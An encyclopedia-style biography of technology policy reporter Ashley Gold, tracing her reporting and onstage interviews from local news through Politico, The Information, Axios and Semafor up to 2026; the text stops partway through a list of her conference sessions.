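# Ashley Gold: career as a Washington technology policy reporter

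## From local news to technology policy, 2011 to 2020

Ashley Gold is an American journalist who has covered technology policy from Washington for Politico, The Information and Axios. She previously covered local news in Pennsylvania, health technology, and general politics for the BBC. She joined Axios in July 2020 and left for Semafor in 2026.

A beat is the subject that editors assign a reporter to cover continuously. A reporter on the technology policy beat in Washington follows bills and hearings in Congress, court cases, technology companies' lobbyists, and agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet providers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Subscription policy services cover these subjects in much finer detail than a general newspaper, which reports only the few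 developments that matter to most of its readers. Their customers are mainly lobbyists, officials and other professionals who need to know about a draft bill or a witness list before it becomes general news. These services also sell early access. Bloomberg Government, for example, put a notice above Cornillie's *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That’s Short on Details, Funding* telling readers that subscribers get such stories first. Gold worked twice for another such service, Politico Pro, the subscription arm of the news organisation Politico.

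### Local news, health IT and the BBC

Gold graduated from Penn State University with a journalism degree in 2011 and began covering local news as a metro reporter at the Reading Eagle in Pennsylvania. Her staff biography at The Information lists this job as the start of her career, as does *Ashley Gold*, a shorter profile from her Politico years on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

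According to Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism, Gold was opinion page editor of The Daily Collegian, Penn State's student newspaper, and a metro desk intern at the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review. *Axios hires Gold as tech policy reporter* (Ahmed, 2020), a notice on the same website, lists both papers and adds the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle, Whirl Magazine and a post as US media and communications associate at The Israel Project, a pro-Israel advocacy group. Her biographies at The Information and ITIF omit all five. Short biographies often leave out student papers and internships, so most of these omissions are unremarkable. The Israel Project post is different because its title suggests communications work rather than reporting. Ahmed is the only source for the post and gives no dates. The list runs roughly backwards in time and places the post between FierceMarkets and the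 Reading Eagle, which weakly suggests that it came after her time at the Reading Eagle.

Gold first specialised at FierceMarkets, a publisher of trade news, as an associate editor covering health IT, the computer systems that hospitals, doctors and insurers use. She then moved to Politico Pro, where she helped launch its eHealth section for subscribers who follow government policy on health technology. She next worked as an online reporter in the BBC's Washington bureau, covering breaking news and politics in the United States and Canada, including the 2016 presidential election.

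None of the biographies dates these three jobs. *The Information hires Politico's Gold* (Roush, 2018) reprinted an announcement of 3 December 2018 in which her next employer wrote that she had covered Congress and technology for Politico for the past two and a half years. That puts her return to Politico around mid-2016. Her work at FierceMarkets, on the eHealth launch and at the BBC therefore all fell within roughly five years of her graduation, and her election reporting for the BBC probably covered the primaries rather than the autumn campaign.

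### Technology reporter at Politico, 2016 to 2018

Gold's second job at Politico was broader than her first. According to her biography at The Information, she covered technology policy in Congress, in the federal agencies and at the Supreme Court. In February 2017 she also spoke on an ITIF panel about the tone of technology reporting.

From 7 to 10 June of that year, she took part in the Journalist Law School, a fellowship for working reporters that Loyola Law School in Los Angeles has run since 2006. Loyola's *2017 Journalist Law School Fellows* lists her among some forty participants, along with reporters from the Associated Press, The Wall Street Journal and the BBC. The teaching covered constitutional, criminal and civil law. Loyola's *Journalist Law School Benefits Both Journalists & Students* also mentions panels on subjects including the change of membership at the Supreme Court,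 health care legislation and artificial intelligence.

Much of the technology news in Congress that year concerned internet providers. In 2015 the FCC had classified them as "common carriers" under Title II of the Communications Act, which governs telephone companies. This let the agency enforce net neutrality, the principle that a provider may not block or slow particular traffic or sell faster delivery. The FCC later wrote privacy rules for broadband customers. In March 2017 the House voted to rescind the privacy rules, and Gold wrote about what would come next.

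Benton Institute's *Ashley Gold*, an index of her articles kept by a nonprofit that follows communications policy, has a long summary of that story. The White House had already announced that President Trump planned to sign the resolution. Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, seemed to favour undoing Title II altogether over writing new privacy rules to match the FTC's. Greg Walden, the Republican chairman of the House Commerce Committee, argued that repealing Title II "solves the whole problem", because the FTC has no authority over common carriers and so could not take over the privacy of broadband customers while Title II applied to broadband. Repeal would also remove the legal basis of the net neutrality rules, so the vote on customer data mattered to both sides of the net neutrality debate. Walden wanted Congress to ban blocking, throttling and paid priority by statute instead, and believed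 that both parties agreed on those bans.

When the FCC voted to repeal the net neutrality rules in December 2017, Gold's story again covered the next step. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on communications and technology, promised in a Twitter video that day to put forward a bill the following week. A lobbyist who subscribed to Politico Pro could learn from the story that the dispute was moving from the agency back to Congress, and whose bill to expect and when.

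Gold also wrote about the industry's workforce. "Whose boats is tech really lifting?" contrasted the technology sector's wealth with its lack of diversity in a country that was becoming more diverse. The sector then had four of the world's five most valuable companies. According to the story, even companies that sincerely wanted to change had few policies to choose from that had been shown to improve diversity over the long term.

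In 2018 Gold shifted her focus from internet providers to Google, Facebook and Twitter. "The GOP's midterm playbook: Bash tech" reported that Republican leaders, facing a difficult midterm election, were targeting the technology industry because they considered it biased against conservatives. A related story examined what Trump could do to Google. Gold reported that he had few direct means, but that antitrust officials at the Justice Department or the FTC could investigate whether the company was abusing its dominance in search, and his allies in Congress could call its executives to more hearings. In another story, Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's legal and policy chief, said the company's leniency towards newsworthy world leaders was not a "blanket exception" for Trump or anyone else.

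The politics of privacy legislation were different because part of the industry wanted it. John Thune, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was suggesting that Congress should legislate, and Gold looked ahead to a push in 2019. She reported that many technology and telecoms companies would welcome a federal law because the alternative was a patchwork of state rules, such as California's, which could be more onerous. Shortly before the election, she wrote that a Democratic House would also have its best chance of passing legislation on privacy. Representative Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, predicted a "tug of war" over the issue.

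The announcement that Roush reprinted credits Gold with scoops on technology executives' invitations to congressional hearings and on bills that mattered to the industry, and with reporting on the political motives behind the backlash against large technology companies. This praise came from her employer, but the Benton Institute's list of her work supports it fairly well. In one article, Kevin McCarthy, the House majority leader, conceded that he still had to talk to the committees about a Google hearing, two days after saying that the company's invitation was on its way. Three committees could claim the hearing. The story was small and mainly of interest to people in Washington, including Google's lobbyists.

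### The Information, 2019 to 2020

The Information is a San Francisco-based subscription news site about the technology business. Its readers are mostly interested in companies and investment, so a Washington reporter there writes about policy for a different audience from Politico Pro's. When Jessica Lessin, the editor in chief, and Martin Peers, the managing editor, announced the Washington bureau, they said they were opening it because the events of 2018 had made political and regulatory pressure a large part of the technology story, which they meant to cover aggressively. Gold would play a leading role and work with colleagues in San Francisco and New York. She started on 2 January 2019.

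Accounts of her part in the bureau vary a little. FAS's *Ashley Gold*, a later profile from the Federation of American Scientists, credits her with establishing it, while Lessin and Peers wrote that "we" were opening it, with her as a Washington-based reporter. For at least part of the time, she had a colleague there, Christopher Stern, with whom she shared several bylines. The Information's *Christopher Stern* describes him as based in Washington, with many years spent on technology policy for The Washington Post and other publications.

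One of her first stories for The Information, in January 2019, was about Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet companies from liability for most of what their users post. She had already reported at Politico that lawmakers in the United States and Europe were starting to weaken such protections out of concern about hoaxes and hate speech. She now wrote that the growing challenge to Section 230 had intensified lobbying on both sides, and that the issue was becoming as far-reaching as privacy. NetChoice, a trade association whose members included Facebook, Google and Airbnb, was explaining the law to new members of Congress. Its president, Carl Szabo, told Gold that Yelp reviews, Patreon and GoFundMe could not exist without it. NetChoice reposted the passage as *Tech’s Next Big Battle*.

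Facebook was the company under most pressure that winter. Gold's headlines from The Information and the weeks that followed include regulators discussing a fine for the company, lawmakers pressing Mark Zuckerberg about a Facebook research project, and senators writing to Facebook, Google and Apple about the monitoring of teenagers' data. In the middle of this came "Facebook Hiring Tech Industry Critics to Staff DC Privacy Policy Team". Benton Institute's *Facebook just hired a handful of its toughest privacy critics* (2019) links to her story and names the three people:

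- Nate Cardozo, formerly an attorney at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group;
- Robyn Greene, an attorney who had worked at the Open Technology Institute in Washington; and
- Nathan White, who was about to leave the advocacy group Access Now.

Cardozo was the surprising hire because he had written in 2015 that Facebook's "business model depends on our collective confusion and apathy about privacy", and he was now to work on privacy at WhatsApp, which Facebook owned. Fortune (2019) reported that Rob Sherman, Facebook's deputy chief privacy officer, described the appointments as a way to bring in people who could look critically at the company's products and policies. The hires also gave Facebook three people with inside knowledge of its opponents in Washington. The story may have suited a Washington reporter at a business publication because it concerned both a staffing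 decision and a lobbying problem.

In February 2019, The Information published Gold's story "Trump to Sign Executive Order on AI". Trump signed the order on 11 February and called the programme the American Artificial Intelligence Initiative. The order directed federal agencies to put more of their resources into AI. Detrick (2019), in *Trump Set to Announce 'American Artificial Intelligence Initiative'*, listed research, promotion and worker training among its aims and noted that it had no specific budget. Cornillie also reported for Bloomberg Government that agencies were to give AI priority without new money. Amir Husain, who ran the AI developer SparkCognition, asked Cornillie what exactly the strategy was. AI later became a much larger part of Gold's work at Axios, where she co-wrote the newsletter AI+ Government.

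For the rest of 2019 she mainly covered antitrust, as the possibilities she had outlined at Politico the year before turned into investigations. At The Information she wrote about federal and state inquiries gathering pace and about hints from Facebook and Snap of their antitrust strategies. She also followed Google's Washington operation closely, with one story on vacancies in key posts there as regulatory pressure mounted and a later one on the company's hiring of a Republican congressional staffer as its chief Washington lobbyist. With Stern she wrote "Tech's Frontline in Washington, D.C.", which The Information lists beside a story on Senator Elizabeth Warren's demand that the Justice Department's antitrust chief recuse himself from cases involving Google and Apple. In December Attorney General William Barr indicated that the department's investigations would end the following year. In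 her first weeks at the publication, Gold had reported on lawmakers questioning Barr, then a nominee, about technology companies.

Privacy legislation moved more slowly. Technology companies had feared a patchwork of state laws in 2018, but late in 2019 Gold published an article in The Information headlined "State Privacy Legislation Stalls Despite High Hopes".

Early in 2020, Gold reported for The Information that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had hired two more Washington lobbying firms, one with a strong connection to Trump. She then wrote about coronavirus conspiracy theories spreading on WhatsApp, where encryption prevents some of the usual forms of moderation.

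By March most of her stories concerned Covid-19, and several were about technology companies' requests or offers to the government. While Congress was still negotiating its stimulus package, Gold reported that technology platforms wanted it to include the gig workers and hosts who earned their income through them. She also reported that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, was putting $20 million into helping customers develop diagnostics and tests. She and a colleague, Priya Anand, wrote about the chance that the pandemic would strengthen Amazon's position in retail.

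Her Oracle story combined the two subjects she had covered at Politico, health technology and the industry's relations with government. According to the summary in The Information, the software company was talking to the White House about an online platform that might track the use of chloroquine, a malaria drug, against Covid-19, a use the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle to help US government test malaria drugs for coronavirus treatment* (2020), which drew on a New York Times report, said that the FDA and other health agencies would use the platform to analyse how two malaria drugs performed in patients. The headline on Gold's story had Oracle discussing "promoting" the drugs, while SiliconANGLE described help with clinical trials. The difference mattered because Trump had been publicly enthusiastic about the drugs, and promoting an unapproved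 use is different from neutrally recording results. Officials were still working out the details in late March.

In April she and Stern reported that technology chief executives were surprised when the White House announced a task force of more than 200 executives and other business figures to advise on reopening the economy. Axios' *The White House's committee to reopen America* (2020) dates the announcement to 14 April and supports their report. The White House had put the group together within a day, and several participants whom Axios contacted that night did not know what their role was.

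### Freelance work and the move to Axios

The last stories on Gold's page at The Information date from that spring, with a Q&A about Microsoft's approach to Covid-19 cybersecurity at the top. Talking Biz News then reported, based on her tweet, that she was leaving to freelance on technology, health care, Congress and general assignments. The undated notice gives no reason for the move. The Federation of American Scientists' profile describes her freelance work as technology and health reporting, which matches the plan in her tweet and her two existing specialities. On 14 July 2020 Ahmed reported that Gold had joined Axios as a technology policy reporter. The task force story had appeared in mid-April, so she cannot have freelanced for much more than three months.

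## Reporting at Axios, 2020 to 2026, and the move to Semafor

Gold spent about six years at the news site Axios, where she held three posts. She started in July 2020 as a technology policy reporter, then did the same job with Maria Curi for Axios Pro, the site's subscription policy service. Her last post was senior technology policy reporter and co-author of the weekly newsletter AI+ Government. Her biographies do not give dates for either change, but she held the senior title by April 2026, when HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco, listed her as a speaker under that title.

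HumanX described her beat as "big tech and regulators", which would also have fitted her work at Politico and The Information. Axios' staff page that spring said she covered technology, AI and world governments. The five recent stories it listed, published between 1 and 5 May 2026, were all about AI. They show how far her beat had moved, though not when it changed. She had covered President Trump's order promoting AI in 2019, and by May 2026 his administration was discussing whether to inspect AI models before their release.

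Much of this discussion was a response to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that could find security flaws in software unusually quickly. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), one of the five stories, called it the first model to cause panic in Washington. Anthropic had withheld it from the public over safety concerns, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's capabilities.

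### Washington's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on how the military could use the company's AI in classified settings. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two sides went to court. At one point the White House considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely.

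In the last days of April, Curi and Gold were first to report that the White House was developing guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and adopt new Anthropic models. Gold's *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), published on 1 May with a contribution from Curi, analyzed why the White House was changing course. Agencies had begun testing Mythos despite the Pentagon's position, and the White House had concluded that it needed a company it had been fighting.

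Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law at George Washington University, told Gold that when the government regulates through contracts, the agency that negotiates a contract gains a great deal of power, because its terms in practice become policy for the whole administration. Other agencies then look for exemptions because they do not want to be bound by a failed Pentagon negotiation. On this account, the guidance that Curi and Gold had reported was a predictable result of letting one department set the terms for all, whatever anyone felt about Anthropic.

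Gold wrote that executive action might not end the standoff, and quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's testimony that "an ideological lunatic" ran the company. The version in that day's *AI+ Government* (2026), from Axios, added that the Pentagon had just reached agreements with seven other companies to use their AI on classified networks. Six days later, an interviewer asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whether he saw a resolution. He replied, "Not at the Department of War, no," using the administration's name for the Defense Department. *AI+ Government* reported the exchange on 8 May.

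Relations with the rest of the government also remained fragile. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) reported that in June the administration, citing security, blocked foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, another advanced Anthropic model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the episode, which took the company's models offline, partly to personality clashes and partly to the government's struggle to keep up with the technology. Anthropic's technical staff planned to meet with the Commerce Department, and other meetings were scheduled with the CIA and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. An administration official told Axios that the immediate crisis was over but "longterm we have a problem".

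### Safety reviews and government testing

On 4 May 2026, Gold and fellow Axios reporter Sam Sabin published *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would test the safety of AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. Two unnamed sources said the plan was fairly far along, and one said work on it had begun before Mythos. The previous week, the office had met separately with technology and cybersecurity companies and with trade groups.

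Axios did its own reporting on the Pentagon framework, which would have tested only AI that governments deployed. Gold and Sabin credited The New York Times with a broader story the same day, about a possible executive order that could direct several agencies to test new models. That order could have covered models meant for the general market.

The story also noted that on his first day in office Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had contained many of the ideas now under discussion. Axios later corrected its description of Biden's order, which had required developers to submit the results of their own safety tests but had not provided for independent government tests. The correction weakens the comparison, because a Pentagon testing programme would have gone further than Biden's order.

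The next day Gold covered a more definite step in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department had announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test frontier AI models, the most capable ones available, from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The story was not a scoop because it was based on this announcement. Under agreements with the three companies, government staff could evaluate models before and after public release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024, which the department had renegotiated to fit Trump's AI policy.

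CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it and was expected to shift its focus from safety to faster development, but CAISI kept testing models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its new director, Chris Fall, had replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who had reportedly been forced out after four days.

*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, also from 5 May, connected these developments. White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first without the power to block their release, a much weaker approach than licensing. According to Axios' sources, the AI companies were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures, and an agreement might be weeks away.

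It took longer, and the result was milder. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that future models might have to be proven safe "just like an FDA drug". Other officials quickly played this down, and Hassett later said nobody wanted a large new bureaucracy to approve AI. By 13 May, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) was reporting a dispute over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should handle testing. CAISI staff had also received orders, without explanation, to take down the web page about the new testing agreements.

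Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, with technology executives present. The signing was called off hours beforehand, after one of his top advisers and some of the executives objected, according to the next day's AI+ Government. He signed an order in June, which the 12 June edition described as focused on cybersecurity and national security, with voluntary cooperation from developers and no formal requirements. A week later the newsletter called the administration's approach a "shadow AI policy", because officials were intervening case by case without publishing any rules.

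Talks on voluntary standards for releasing advanced models were under way by July, according to a Financial Times story cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI continued under another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

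Gold's early May reports therefore described a real debate that was still unresolved. She and Sabin had warned that specific proposals were changing often, and a White House official had told them that talk of executive orders was speculation.

### Export controls and Congress

Gold's other story of 1 May, *House Foreign Affairs lawmakers head to Silicon Valley to talk AI exports* (2026), reported that members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee planned to visit leading technology companies the following week. They were to discuss AI and export controls, the rules on what technology can be sold abroad. Axios labelled the story a scoop and cited an invitation it had seen.

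The trip by a few lawmakers was a small story, but its timing made it useful to companies that sell chips. On 22 April the committee had approved several bipartisan bills to restrict the flow of AI technology to China. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that members of both parties wanted to close what they saw as loopholes giving China access to Nvidia's chips. The Trump administration had held back from significant new curbs, and toolmakers were worried about limits on their own shipments. The lawmakers were about to meet an industry with a direct interest in their bills.

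The disagreement between Congress and the White House continued during Trump's visit to Beijing later that month. The 15 May edition of AI+ Government reported that Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, opposed giving China access to Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that Anthropic had called for stricter export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. A Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, only about eight months behind the most advanced American models.

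### The range of AI+ Government

In the newsletter, Gold and Curi could cover subjects that did not fit a single breaking story. The five editions on Gold's staff page from 3 April to 1 May 2026 led with California's AI rules, big ideas about AI, divisions over data centres, missed federal deadlines and the change of policy on Anthropic.

The 24 April edition covered missed deadlines under Trump's December 2025 order aimed at state laws on AI. Three of the steps the order required, including Federal Trade Commission guidance on consumer protection law, were due on 11 March, but more than a month later the agencies had neither completed nor announced them. The newsletter concluded that the delays cast doubt on how forcefully the administration could restrain the states.

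Gold also covered state governments' use of AI. On 1 May she had an exclusive on an analysis by Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology. The group found that states were quickly starting low-risk pilot projects, such as public chatbots and fraud detection tools, but had not worked out how to measure the results. Utah, New Jersey and Texas were among the leaders, while Florida and Kansas were among the states at the earliest stage. The tools could create more work for staff in the short term.

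The same edition covered Senator Bernie Sanders' call for the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety, against the usual view in both parties that the two countries are in a race. It also followed two competing Senate proposals on children and chatbots:

- the GUARD Act, which would ban chatbot companions for under-18s and had just passed the Judiciary Committee by 22 votes to 0; and
- the CHATBOT Act, which would make AI companies offer family accounts so that parents could control how their children used chatbots.

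The 8 May edition also included news from outside Washington. John Frank of Axios Denver reported on Colorado lawmakers' plan to replace their state's AI law with rules more acceptable to the industry. The edition also cited a report by Politico Pro, Gold's former employer, that European legislators had agreed to pause restrictions on high-risk uses of AI.

On 15 May the newsletter covered a change in the industry's attitude to state laws. AI companies still wanted a single federal standard, as technology companies had in the 2018 privacy debate, but OpenAI and Anthropic were also backing an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI developers. California and New York already had similar laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called this "reverse federalism", meaning that if enough large states passed matching laws, the country would have a national standard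 without an act of Congress.

That edition also carried two scoops about Congress. The first was that 32 House members from both parties had urged the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to respond to AI models that could find software flaws faster than companies could fix them. The second, closer to Gold's 2018 reporting on the proposed Google hearing, was that Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Judiciary Committee, had invited the chief executives of Meta, Alphabet, TikTok and Snap to a hearing on 23 June. None had formally accepted.

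### The move to Semafor

In August 2026 the trade publication Deadline reported that Gold was joining the news site Semafor as senior technology correspondent, covering subjects including AI and global politics. Axios ended its AI+ Government newsletter on 25 September and directed readers to another newsletter, AI+, for its AI policy news.

Gold kept following the same debates. On 24 September, in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (2026), she reported that Senator Todd Young of Indiana wanted formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers. On 6 October, in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026), she reported that two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced the unpublished testing framework. Both exclusives drew on letters from senators, whereas her May story on the Pentagon plan had relied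 on unnamed sources describing private discussions.

Semafor also publishes articles labelled "View", in which reporters give their own judgement. In *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (2 October 2026), Gold wrote that the technology industry faced "strange headwinds" after meeting Trump. The White House had welcomed the industry's leaders warmly, but they were preparing for a Democratic-controlled Congress.

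Two View articles from September were more critical of the administration. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026), she described the White House and its allies as "lonely in their insistence" that American AI should accelerate without government ground rules. In *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems* (2026), she called Trump's promise to appoint an "AI czar" an attempt to smooth over the industry's bad publicity and doubted it would work. A week later, she reported in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (2026) that it was unclear whether the appointment was still a White House priority.

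## Events and interviews on stage

Gold has also interviewed many of the politicians and officials on her beat in front of an audience, mostly at Axios events in Washington. She was usually the moderator, but at one event for another organisation she was the emcee and only introduced the speakers and ran the programme. Moderators often raise arguments they do not agree with, so her questions are not evidence of her opinions.

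### Early appearances, 2017 to 2023

ITIF lists one event under Gold's name, "Is Tech Reporting Too Pessimistic About Tech?", held on 22 February 2017, when she was a reporter at Politico Pro. The think tank presented a report which found that the tone of media coverage had become notably more pessimistic over thirty years, then held a panel discussion. Benton's *Is Tech Reporting Pessimistic About Tech?* (2017), a notice of the event, says ITIF was interested because coverage shapes public opinion, which affects policy. Gold was probably a panellist, since the panel was about trends in technology reporting, but neither ITIF's listing nor the notice states her role or records anything she said.

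Her role at SXSW, the annual technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas, is even less clear. SXSW has a 2023 speaker page for her, but the page lists no session.

Gold's first onstage interview with a published account took place on 30 March 2023 at the Hawk 'n' Dove, a bar near the Capitol. Axios (2023) announced the event that morning as a "kickoff happy hour" for the policy newsletter that Gold and Maria Curi wrote for Axios Pro. Gold's guest was Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who helped write the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Gold reported in Axios' *Sen. Ed Markey urges Congress to pass children's online privacy bill* (2023) that Markey wanted Congress to protect children and teenagers first and leave a general privacy law until later. He said he wanted "a bill for everybody" but was tired of disputes over a general bill delaying protection for the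 most vulnerable. He called new state laws on the subject, including Utah's, "a response to paralysis in Washington". He also wanted the next FCC commissioner to support writing net neutrality into law. Gold had covered net neutrality at Politico.

Gold was the guest on *DC & Tech Hot Topics*, an episode of the podcast Tech'ed Up released on 27 July 2023. The host, Niki Christoff, had previously worked at technology companies. Gold had been on the show once before, for *Antitrust*, an episode about the government's action against large technology companies.

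Christoff asked what Congress might get done on technology. Gold named AI, because Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was leading the discussions himself and had promised a package of bills. She told Tech'ed Up that the talks were still "at a pretty high level", but that she had not seen lawmakers take a technology issue so seriously for a while. She thought any new law on privacy or online content would have to be about children. Members of both parties wanted one, although some preferred to weaken Section 230 and others, like Markey, wanted stronger privacy rules. She expected little from the antitrust bills, which had lost their leading supporters in the House, and said Congress could not finish even the bills that everyone agreed on. Nearly all of this was forecasting, though she showed a preference of her own when she said that a general consumer privacy law was "unfortunately"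 still far off.

### Conversations about AI, 2023 and 2024

On 7 September 2023, Gold and Curi led the interviews at an evening reception in Washington about generative AI. Their guests were Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Axios' *Navigating AI's Power and Possibilities* (2023) reports both interviews but does not say which reporter questioned which guest. Asked about partisan divides over AI, Warner said he had attended dozens of sessions with other members and had seen "no default to partisan corners". But he had not seen much legislative text, while the European Union and China were already making rules. Reeve Givens wanted the debate to include older uses of AI, such as its use by employers, lenders, insurers and the police to make decisions about people. She thought Congress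 and the executive branch both had a role.

Five days later Gold interviewed Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, at another Axios Pro happy hour at the Hawk 'n' Dove. The invitation, Axios' *Happenings on the Hill* (2023), listed the topic as whether the country needed a new agency to regulate technology platforms, which Bennet had a bill to create. According to Axios (2023), he told Gold that Congress should learn from its failure to regulate social media, and that an independent agency could develop rules case by case, as courts do under common law. His models were the FDA and the FCC. He admitted that some Republicans were wary of adding an agency, but said other members were beginning to concede they lacked the expertise to regulate AI themselves.

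*As Tech CEOs Come to Washington, Bennet Pushes For New Federal Body* (2023), from Sen. Michael Bennet's office, includes a blunter remark from the same interview: "I don't think Congress will ever effectively legislate." He said the same of the White House. Schumer, who held his first AI forum with technology executives that week, told Axios there was support in the room for an agency but did not endorse the idea himself.

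Gold and Curi next hosted a joint event on 28 February 2024, about the government's role in AI. They interviewed Republican Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, Democratic Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey, and Alan Davidson, head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms and internet policy. Axios' *A conversation on AI governance & growth* again does not identify which reporter asked each question.

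Davidson gave the most specific answer. His agency was developing a policy on open foundation models, which developers release for others to download and adapt. He said many people had first thought openness would create serious safety risks. Others argued that it helped competition and innovation, and he did not want the most important AI technologies to be "just kept in the hands of a few large companies". Booker hoped AI would bring breakthroughs that levelled the playing field. Rounds, who was helping to write the report of a bipartisan working group on AI in Congress, said it would offer "very general guidelines" and ideas for bills, with no deadline. This was much less than the package of bills Schumer had promised when Gold spoke to Christoff the previous summer.

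### The 2025 summits

The Axios AI+ Summit in New York on 4 June 2025 was mostly about business. Gold interviewed Rohit Agarwal, chief executive of The Weather Company, about forecasts that also tell people what to do. His example, included in Axios' list of the summit's top moments, was advice on when to walk the dog. An AI system could combine the forecast with signs that a user has a pet, usually walks it in the morning or afternoon, and owns a breed that needs a lot of exercise. Agarwal also saw uses for businesses that depend on the weather. The published account does not cover how the company would collect or protect such personal data.

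Gold interviewed Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, at the Axios AI+ DC Summit on 17 September 2025. FINN Partners' *Who's Shaping the AI Debate?* (2025), an account by a public relations firm employee who attended, names Gold as his interviewer. She asked him about a moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans had tried to put a ten-year ban on such laws into that summer's tax and spending bill but had left it out of the final version. Cruz said that the idea was still alive and that he was working on it with the White House, according to Axios (2025).

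Cruz's reasoning, according to the automated transcript in PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*, was that the United States has a national market and could not beat China with "50 contradictory standards in 50 states", and that cities would add their own. He asked whether the audience wanted Gavin Newsom, California's governor, setting AI rules for the whole country.

According to FINN Partners, Cruz also praised President Clinton's "light touch" approach to the early internet and described a 14-year-old constituent whose image someone had used in a sexual deepfake. His remedy was the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove such images. The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* quotes him calling it "the only law in modern times regulating AI". The committee combined his remarks from the Axios summit with those from a Politico summit the same week, so he may not have said this to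 Gold. If he was right, Gold's 2023 forecast was more accurate about children's safety than about Schumer's AI package, since teenage girls are among the main victims of the images the law covers.

### Washington and San Francisco, 2026

Gold also moderated at the next Washington summit, in March 2026. Axios held two smaller events beforehand, and at a reception on 24 March she interviewed Stephen Miller, the District of Columbia's chief technology officer. Miller told her that callers to 311, the city's number for non-emergency services, now first hear an AI asking why they are calling. He said services had become faster and more reliable, though Axios' report of the reception (2026) gives no figures from him. Curi interviewed the evening's other guest, Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, who argued that the Constitution leaves states considerable power over public safety,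 including over matters such as deepfakes.

At the main summit the next day, Gold interviewed Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The week before, the White House had released a four-page framework asking Congress to override some state AI laws and set a national standard.

According to Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills* (2026), Kratsios told Gold that the framework was in "early innings" and that the administration wanted legislation as soon as possible. When she pressed him on public fears about jobs and child safety, he repeatedly returned to a pledge by technology companies to "build, bring or buy their own power" for new data centres. The next day's Axios AI+ newsletter (2026) noted that he had offered no new specifics on AI guardrails. He was more forthcoming about writers, musicians and film-makers,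 and said the framework should stop AI companies from using their work commercially without payment.

Hawley told Gold that Congress should begin by stopping AI chatbots from targeting children. He doubted lawmakers would agree on anything if they could not manage that, according to Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026). He hoped the Judiciary Committee would soon take up his GUARD Act, which it did the next month. On the day of the interview, a jury had found Meta and YouTube negligent in a social media addiction case, and he hoped the verdict would be a "wake-up call to Congress". He also had some sympathy with Bernie Sanders' new bill to pause data centre construction, saying it "gets at" local worries about electricity bills and water. Warner called a pause "idiocy" in his interview with Curi at the summit.

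Hawley had moved closer to the White House on state laws. Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a 'give and take' on state AI* (2026) reported that he had voted in 2025 to remove the moratorium that Cruz still wanted, but saw the new framework as "a very different thing" because it called for a federal standard as well as limits on the states. He wanted state laws on children's safety to stay in force "no matter what". Kratsios said at the summit that Congress could not override state laws "without other stuff attached to it", and that states would still decide how to buy AI for their own use. Six months earlier, Cruz had told Gold that he opposed differing state standards in general. Republicans now disagreed more about which state laws to spare.

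Two weeks later Gold took part in three sessions at the HumanX conference in San Francisco, according to HumanX:

- "Power, Policy, and the AI Race" on 7 April, about governments trying to keep up with the technology;
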